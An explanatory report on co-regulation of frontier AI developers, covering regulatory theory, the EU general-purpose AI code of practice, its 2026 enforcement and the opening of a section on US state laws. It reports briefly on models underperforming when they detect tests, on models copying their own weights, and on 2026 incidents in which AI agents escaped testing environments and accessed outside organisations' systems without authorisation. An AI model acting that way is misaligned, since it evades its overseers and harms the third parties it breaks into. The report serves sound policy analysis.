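# Co-regulation of frontier AI developers: monitoring, reporting and review in seven frameworks, and the responses to them

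## What co-regulation is and how it applies to frontier AI

In co-regulation, the state sets an industry's duties by law and keeps the power to enforce them, while companies or private bodies write much of the detail or do much of the checking. Governments have used it for broadcasting, stockbroking, food processing, coal mining and the handling of dangerous chemicals. Legislators in Europe, North America and Australia now apply it, or propose to apply it, to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

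Those companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a foundation model as a general-purpose system that takes large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. It defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time. Laws use thresholds, such as the amount of computation used in training, to determine which models count as frontier models.

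Most of the rules for these companies rely on a safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks from its models, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it does about them. Many of the rules also have to deal with internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, often before any public release. Staff may have a new model write code or run experiments before any customer has seen it, so a duty that begins on the day of release comes too late for anything that goes wrong before then.

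### The scale from self-regulation to direct regulation

*Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015), by Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, places forms of regulation on a continuum from no regulation to direct government regulation. Under self-regulation, an industry writes, runs and enforces its own rules, and no law backs them if enforcement fails. ACMA says pure self-regulation is rare. Under direct regulation, a legislature or agency writes the rules, government inspectors check that companies comply, and an agency or court punishes those that don't. Co-regulation lies between the two. Australian broadcasters, for example, draft codes of practice and register them with ACMA. Viewers complain to the broadcaster first, then to ACMA if the answer is unsatisfactory.

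| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies or their trade body | Companies or their trade body | The trade body, or nobody |
| Co-regulation | The state sets the duties; companies or private bodies supply detail | Companies, private reviewers and an agency, in varying shares | An agency or court, sometimes after a private body has acted |
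| Direct regulation | A legislature or agency | Government inspectors | An agency or court |

Codes of practice appear at nearly every point on the scale. The last column matters most because two codes with identical wording can differ completely in force, depending on whether anyone outside the industry can act on a breach. For instance, signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the code operates under a binding statute.

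Official definitions of co-regulation vary in emphasis. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) defined it as a mechanism by which a legislative act entrusts its objectives to recognised parties in the field, such as companies, unions or associations. Under that definition, co-regulation requires legislation. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* places quasi-regulation between self-regulation and co-regulation. Quasi-regulation usually covers cases where a government presses an industry to follow a code without making the code law.

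### Enforced self-regulation and the pyramid of sanctions

The best-known theory of this middle ground comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They use "coregulation" only for schemes in which an industry association regulates its members and government oversees or ratifies the result. Their own proposal, enforced self-regulation, applies to each company individually.

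Under this scheme, government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too lax, and public interest groups comment on the draft. The company sets up an internal compliance group, which does most of the inspecting, while government inspectors audit the group's independence and toughness. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the approved rules is also an offence.

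No industry had the whole scheme in 1992, but parts of it existed. American coal mines could write their own plans for supporting the roof, subject to approval by the federal mine safety agency. After a fatal roof fall, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence for failing to follow such a plan. Safety frameworks for AI are similar in that each developer writes its own. Laws differ on whether anyone must approve the framework and whether departing from it is an offence.

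Part of the argument for the scheme is that industry can supply more inspectors than government. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, the forerunner of FINRA (the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers), inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year, government inspectors reached 5.5 percent of the dealers who were not members. Insiders can also inspect more thoroughly. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite studied, three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, whereas the health department sent one person for one day a year, with notice. Ayres and Braithwaite caution that a company may be better able than government to police itself and still be unwilling to, which is why they want the self-regulation enforced.

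In their account, enforcement should follow a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where the regulator uses persuasion. If a company does not respond, it gets a warning letter, then a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or a suspended licence, and finally it loses its licence permanently. The middle steps make the regulator's threats credible. A regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because the public would find the punishment absurd for most offences. Companies know this and discount the threat. Graded sanctions let the regulator respond proportionately to each step of defiance. They also discourage stalling, because the sanctions become more severe the longer a company delays.

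A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Government begins with self-regulation and makes clear that it will move to stricter forms if self-regulation fails. The next stage is enforced self-regulation, followed by detailed commands with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally commands with automatic punishment. This gives the industry a reason to make the lighter arrangement work.

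The enforcement pyramid has had more influence than the rest of the theory. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that it appealed to officials partly because it endorsed the professional autonomy they already wanted, and that scholars who reduced the theory to the pyramid neglected its normative side. The criticism is fair to the extent that a diagram of sanctions does not show who decides when to escalate, or whether that person wants to.

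### Regulating a firm's own management

Later researchers asked when it makes sense to regulate how a company plans. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule tells a company what equipment or method to use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of emissions. A management-based rule requires the company to identify its hazards, plan against them, and monitor and correct its own work. For example, a 1996 US regulation requires meat plants to find the points in processing where contamination can be controlled, set limits for each, and keep records that government inspectors may read. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government in such schemes as a "meta-regulator", which oversees how well firms regulate themselves.

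The approach suits industries where the regulator can neither measure the harmful output cheaply nor prescribe one technology for all, either because companies differ or because their methods keep changing. Companies may still not plan honestly. Coglianese and Lazer model a company's decision in two stages. Planning costs the company *C*, and carrying out the plan brings it a payoff *M*, which may be negative and is known only after planning. The regulator can impose an expected penalty *P*₁ for not planning and *P*₂ for planning without following through. A company with a finished plan carries it out if *M* > −*P*₂, meaning that any loss from carrying it out is smaller than the expected penalty for not doing so. Where neither planning nor follow-through is profitable, which they think is the most common case, the regulator has to enforce both.

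The model implies that a law that only holds companies to plans they volunteer can discourage them from planning. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company plans if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then force the company to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not planning. For an AI developer, the equivalent is writing a thin safety framework or not running a dangerous-capability test. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to implement must be paired with at least some duty to plan in the open.

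The record in other fields is encouraging but limited. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but did not require them to act on the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and less foodborne illness after the food rules took effect. Researchers can count these harms before and after a rule because they are frequent. The worst harms people fear from frontier AI would be rare or unprecedented, so a few years without one would be little evidence that a new law worked.

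### Why governments consider it for frontier AI

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, because they have the test results, the training records and the staff who can interpret them. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of what the industry discloses. They propose a "trust but verify" approach that draws on the industry's expertise but has outsiders check its claims. Even developers learn some things late, however. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that tying rules to a model's dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but that people often learn of those capabilities only once the model has finished training or is already in use. It therefore bases its scheme on computing power, which a government can observe sooner.

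The other reason is that a company can revise its own rules faster than a government can change a statute. A statute that prescribes a particular safety test may be out of date before it takes effect. Ayres and Braithwaite made the same complaint about environmental and financial rules, which tend to lock in the control methods that were state of the art when the rules were drafted. When a company revises its own rules, the regulator can approve the change without worrying about setting a precedent for other companies. Coglianese and Crum extend the argument to AI generally. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which only work if someone knows where the road goes, and prefer a leash, which allows movement but needs a person to hold it.

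Their case rests largely on the variety of AI products. This argument applies less well to frontier developers, since there are only a few of them and they build broadly similar systems. For frontier AI, the rate of change is the stronger argument.

### Capture, weak standards and conflicts of interest

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Co-regulation raises this risk because the cooperation that helps a regulator learn from companies also gives them years of friendly access to it. Even without bribery, an official who relies on a developer to explain its models may come to see the risks as the developer does, and few people could offer a second opinion. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which gives citizen groups a real place in the process and the means to watch both the regulator and the companies. In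 *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite expects regulation without such third parties to be "captured and corrupted by money power".

Co-regulation can also produce weak standards, even under an honest regulator. A company that drafts its own rules will have its lawyers check every line, and the official who approves them has less time. Vague wording also helps the company during inspections, since a law that requires only "appropriate" procedures gives an inspector little basis for finding a violation. But very precise wording removes the flexibility that co-regulation is meant to provide. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that short rules written for one company leave fewer loopholes than long rules written for all, though they admit that only evidence can settle the question.

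Internal and external checkers both face conflicts of interest. An internal compliance team depends on the company for budgets and promotions, and an outside auditor may depend on it for the next contract. Some drug companies addressed the internal conflict by letting only the chief executive overrule the head of quality control, and only in writing, which made overruling a personal risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that companies that run AI models for customers cannot provide the independent authority that credible verification needs if they alone set the standards. It allows that an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors might do better.

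Another objection is that co-regulation should not be used for dangerous technology at all. According to the ALRC's *Factors in determining regulatory form*, self-regulation, and by extension co-regulation, may be feasible where the risk is low and there is no major public health or safety concern. The European agreement of 2003 likewise ruled out both methods where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. Frontier AI is hardly low-risk. Even Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a fixed national limit on coal dust rather than one that mines could negotiate. The objection is strongest against schemes in which the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and weaker against those in which the state decides that and the developer chooses the means.

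### Monitoring, reporting and review

A law can require monitoring, reporting or review without requiring the other two, though people often confuse them. Monitoring is continuing observation of a model or of a company's practices. For example, a developer might scan a model's activity on its own servers for attempts to get around security controls. Reporting means giving information to an authority. If the scan shows that the model copied confidential files to an outside server, the law may require the developer to send an incident report to a government office within a set number of days. Review is an examination by someone outside the company. For example, an auditor might read the developer's safety framework, ask for the scanning logs and find that the scanning system was switched off for a month.

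Monitoring, reporting and review depend on each other to some degree. A company cannot report what it never observed, and an authority that receives only the company's reports cannot know what is missing from them.

### When a breach pays

A company that weighs only money complies with a rule when

*p* × *L* > *S*

where *p* is the probability that someone detects the breach, *L* is what the company loses if that happens, and *S* is what it saves by not complying. Real companies also care about their reputation for its own sake, and many employees want to obey the law, so the condition describes the hardest case.

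Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping a round of safety tests and launching early, and the fine is $1 million. Even if detection is certain, the developer gains $19 million, so adding inspectors can't make the breach unprofitable. If the chance of detection is one in four, the fine has to exceed $80 million for the developer to lose money on average.

Other losses can make compliance worthwhile when the fine alone cannot. If the regulator can also suspend sales of the model in its market, at a cost to the developer of $150 million, the total loss rises to $151 million, and compliance pays once the chance of detection passes about 13 percent. If instead the only extra loss is $30 million in contracts from customers who hear of the breach, the total is $31 million, and the chance of detection has to reach about 65 percent. The developer loses those contracts only if customers hear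 of the breach, and they will not hear of it through a confidential report to an agency.

The threat of suspension deters a developer only to the extent that it believes the regulator would impose one. If the developer thinks the regulator would suspend sales in one case out of ten, the threat has an expected cost of $15 million. Adding the fine brings the total to $16 million, and breaking the rule is profitable again even when detection is certain. The television licence illustrates the same problem, which is why a regulator needs sanctions between the small fine and the ban.

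Stricter rules alone do not always improve safety. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a formal result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, which shows that as a standard tightens, the cost of complying rises while the expected penalty stays about the same, so more companies risk not complying. Beyond some point, overall safety falls.

Five questions, then, bring out how any co-regulatory scheme for frontier AI works in practice:

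1. **Who writes the rules?** The state may set only a broad duty, or it may also fix the level of risk that a developer's framework has to meet.
2. **Who reports?** The duty may fall on the developer alone or extend to employees and outside evaluators, and it may or may not cover models in internal use.
3. **Who reviews?** It matters who chooses and pays the reviewer, and whether the reviewer sees the underlying records or only the company's summary of them.
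4. **Who can act?** Some body must be able to inspect, fine, order changes or stop a release, and developers must believe that it will.
5. **What does a breach cost?** The answer includes lost sales and lost trust as well as the fine, set against what the developer saved and the chance that anyone finds out.

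## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties, which the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

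### From the statute to the code

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
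- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

A model is presumed to fall into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate models trained with less. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

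The Act leaves it to codes of practice to specify which tests to run under Article 55 and how much risk is too much. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and over 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included developers, small businesses, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. Developers commented on drafts and met the experts in workshops, but did not write the text.

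The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures across the three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The experts delivered the code on 10 July 2025. Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP that it was due in May and arrived three weeks before the duties took effect. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

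Legislators set the duties, the experts wrote the code, and each developer writes its own safety framework under the code.

A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes offer. When inviting developers to sign, it also said that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they followed the code. In practice, a signatory can send the AI Office a report in the code's format, and officials can check it against a known list. A company that does not sign has the same statutory duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them, which requires first persuading officials that its method is good enough.

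The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could find that a signatory had followed the code and still broken the law. However, the Act requires the Commission to take a company's code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### The safety framework

The safety chapter begins with the safety framework. In it, a signatory must set out who in the company is responsible for systemic risk and at which points during development it will run lighter tests. It must also define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. A model might reach one tier when it can give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, for example. At least one tier for each risk must lie above what the model can currently do, and the company must estimate when it will have a model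 that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The company decides what level of risk is acceptable. It must justify its criteria, add a safety margin, and proceed with development, release or use only if the risks meet those criteria. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the company's framework within five business days of its internal approval, but the code has no step at which the Office approves or rejects the framework. This differs greatly from Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, which requires approval in advance. Under the EU scheme, the regulator can object only afterwards, by showing that the framework falls short of the Act.

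Signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they are not following it. The assessment must list any departures from the framework since the last assessment, with reasons. This gives the AI Office specific departures to check, provided the company records them honestly.

### Risk assessment before and after release

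Before release, the developer goes through a full assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds protections and starts again. Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

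It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to public health.

The code requires testers to try to draw out everything the model can do, using at least the techniques that a realistic attacker would have. They must also reduce the chance that the model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, which matters because companies sometimes rush to match a competitor's launch.

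After release, the developer monitors how the model behaves and how people use it. Methods may include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, log analysis, and checks on model reasoning hidden from users. The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to a version with the fewest safety protections. The second version lets evaluators test what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

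### The model report and outside evaluators

The results go into a model report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of the evidence. The developer must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

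The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may first see it on the day of release. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The public sees less, because developers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

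Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model before release. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, but the developer chooses them. The code allows two exceptions to the testing requirement.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no change that materially raises the risk. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. For example, if a cheaper version of its main model scores lower on biology but higher on hacking, the developer might be able to skip the outside biology test, but not the hacking test. A model already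 on the market when the code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception is reasonable while few people can do the work, but it weakens developers' incentive to help increase the supply of evaluators. Under either exception, the developer must justify the omission in its model report.

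Outside testing was contentious in Europe as well as in the United States. CSIS points out that the Act's text does not require it. A developer that refuses to sign the code can therefore argue that internal testing satisfies the law, but the AI Office could still conclude that internal tests alone were inadequate for a particular model.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The statute says only that developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into fixed periods, which run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

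| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

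A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and the code permits delay only in exceptional circumstances. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer has done. The developer then provides updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

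The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report later. If an agent breaks into another company's servers on 1 March and the developer finds the evidence on 20 March, the report is due on 25 March. If the developer had scanned its logs daily, the report would have been due almost three weeks earlier. The code addresses this by requiring developers to keep track of relevant information before any incident occurs, but an outsider would need access to the logs to know whether they did.

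Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the final code, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions left open. Cybersecurity breaches, for example, have their own reporting deadline in the code, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not name them. That definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and infringements of fundamental rights. Under the code, the Act's definitions prevail in any conflict. A developer whose model broke into a server without doing much damage could therefore argue that the Act did not require it to report the breach, even though it had promised to do so by signing the code.

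### The AI Office's powers

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to correct a failing, reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the developer. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

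Under the compliance condition *p* × *L* > *S*, a company of that size that saved €20 million by skipping tests would expect to lose money if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 3.3 percent. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and they may take years to impose any fine. Orders to restrict or withdraw a model may therefore matter more to a developer than the fine.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows the Commission, when it evaluates a model, to ask for access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which makes it harder for the developer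 to prepare the model for particular tests. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it considers any contract they had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission must send a company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before fining it. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and investigative steps restart that period. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. These steps give the AI Office something close to the pyramid of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, although nobody yet knows how readily the office will escalate to heavier sanctions.

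### Enforcement since August 2026

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed this the next day and announced tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. The date had been in some doubt because the EU was postponing other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay concerned high-risk AI systems and did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

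The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before EU authorities, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials now expected developers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler described the supervision before August as very cooperative. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

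Two incidents from the summer then became the first serious test. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss loss-of-control incidents and how well developers can still monitor their models.

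More questions followed in November. They covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices, according to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. After four months of enforcement, the AI Office had asked several rounds of questions but had not opened a formal case against either company.

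Whether it can punish either company is uncertain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the incidents are therefore exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The answer may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market, and on whether attacks on real organisations count as testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does not exempt. If the lawyers are right, the code's commitments on the earlier stages of development would have little statutory force, and much internal deployment could escape enforcement.

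The incidents also exposed a weakness in reporting. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office could not yet have compelled an answer in July. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine only in August, a year after developers' duties began to apply. Virkkunen replied in October that the Office had "started enforcing these rules" and was asking about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use.

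Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with the answers. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe in June 2026, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission also has a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, a lead scientific adviser and the power to hire outside evaluators. These add expertise, but the Office's staff still have to read the reports and decide which ones to doubt.

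In an open letter to EU leaders in November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and the French safety group CeSIA also argued that the most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The implementing act already gives the Commission the legal means to verify such claims, so the letter is best read as a demand for money, staff and willingness to act.

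### Who signed, and who objected

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. No large Chinese developer was on the first list. Many signatories were small firms with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach.

Google signed the code with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe, and objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Under the code, the AI Office must keep the information it receives confidential, as Article 78 of the Act requires, and signatories may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. The text gives less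 support to the concern about approvals, because developers do not need the AI Office's consent before release.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission replied that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. The option to sign a single chapter is useful because a company can accept the safety commitments without first settling an unrelated dispute about training data.

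Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission answered that non-signatories must still comply with the law and might face closer scrutiny. Kaplan had a point about scope, since the code's provisions on outside evaluators and cybersecurity breaches are more specific than anything in the Act. But a voluntary code can go beyond the legal minimum, and a company that objects can comply with the Act in another way. His complaint would be stronger if the AI Office began to treat the code as the only acceptable way to comply.

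In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause or grace period. The EU did not pause the rules for general-purpose models, though the Act already provided a year without enforcement. It later delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

The civil society groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most other participants could do little more in meetings than submit and vote on questions online. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance, saying that developers were the code's main addressees. That explains why the experts needed to hear from developers, but not why others had so much less access. Ayres and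 Braithwaite's tripartism was meant to prevent this kind of imbalance. The reduction from 16 safety commitments to ten is not enough to show that lobbying weakened the code, since some of it may reflect merging and editing.

Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, left the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. The final text partly addresses this concern. It lists freedom of information and democratic processes among the examples that developers must draw on when they look for risks, but neither is among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

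Rights holders were angrier still. In July 2025 a coalition of organisations for authors, performers, publishers and producers called the code a missed opportunity to protect their work and said that the drafters had largely ignored their feedback. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the copyright chapter does require signatories to identify and respect the signals website owners use to reserve their rights against automated collection. The Commission confirmed the whole code as adequate two days after the coalition's statement. Google and xAI were meanwhile complaining that the same chapter went too far. Complaints from both sides suggest that the chapter was a compromise, though they do not show that it was fair.

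### The 2026 push for industry-led standards

A month after enforcement began, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for a larger industry role. According to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026), they argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could change quickly enough to address cybersecurity risks and prevent a competitive "race to the bottom". Leading companies also wanted to coordinate on the pace of frontier development.

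The argument about the race has some force, because no developer gains a lead by skipping tests if all must run them. But industry practice already has considerable influence under the code, which defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best. In many places signatories must go further and meet the "state of the art", because a practice can be common and still inadequate. In the summer's incidents, two of the leading developers, including Anthropic, failed to contain their agents, so a standard based on what leading developers normally do might not have been strict enough.

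The Act already provides a way for industry standards to gain legal weight. The Commission can ask European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, and a developer that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Company engineers do much of the work in these bodies, but the Commission would still decide whether to accept a standard. Developers could therefore lead on the technical detail without also deciding whether the standard was good enough.

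Coordination on pace is more difficult. EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict technical development, unless they meet strict conditions for exemption. Developers that agreed among themselves to slow down would therefore take a legal risk they would avoid if a public authority imposed the limit. The Commission's public statements in the weeks after the proposal dealt with enforcement instead. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models worldwide, and that one of the questions was whether they ran those models in environments the models could not break out of.

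## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's AI Act, but three states have passed their own laws. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that December and an extensive amendment to it in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. New York and Illinois took most of their text from California's law.

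As in the EU, each developer writes its own safety framework. Developers can decline to sign the EU's code of practice, but the state laws require any large company that trains frontier models to publish a framework. The state can sue a company that doesn't follow its own framework.

### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In his veto statement, he asked for rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this led to an expert working group. In the group's report, Bommasani and colleagues proposed "trust but verify".

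The legislature adopted the parts of that proposal that rely on trusting developers more fully than the parts that call for verification. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee presented the audits as a way to carry out the working group's advice on outside assessment, and delayed them until 2030 so that an AI auditing industry had time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Earlier drafts also let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation. Under the final text, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

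### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

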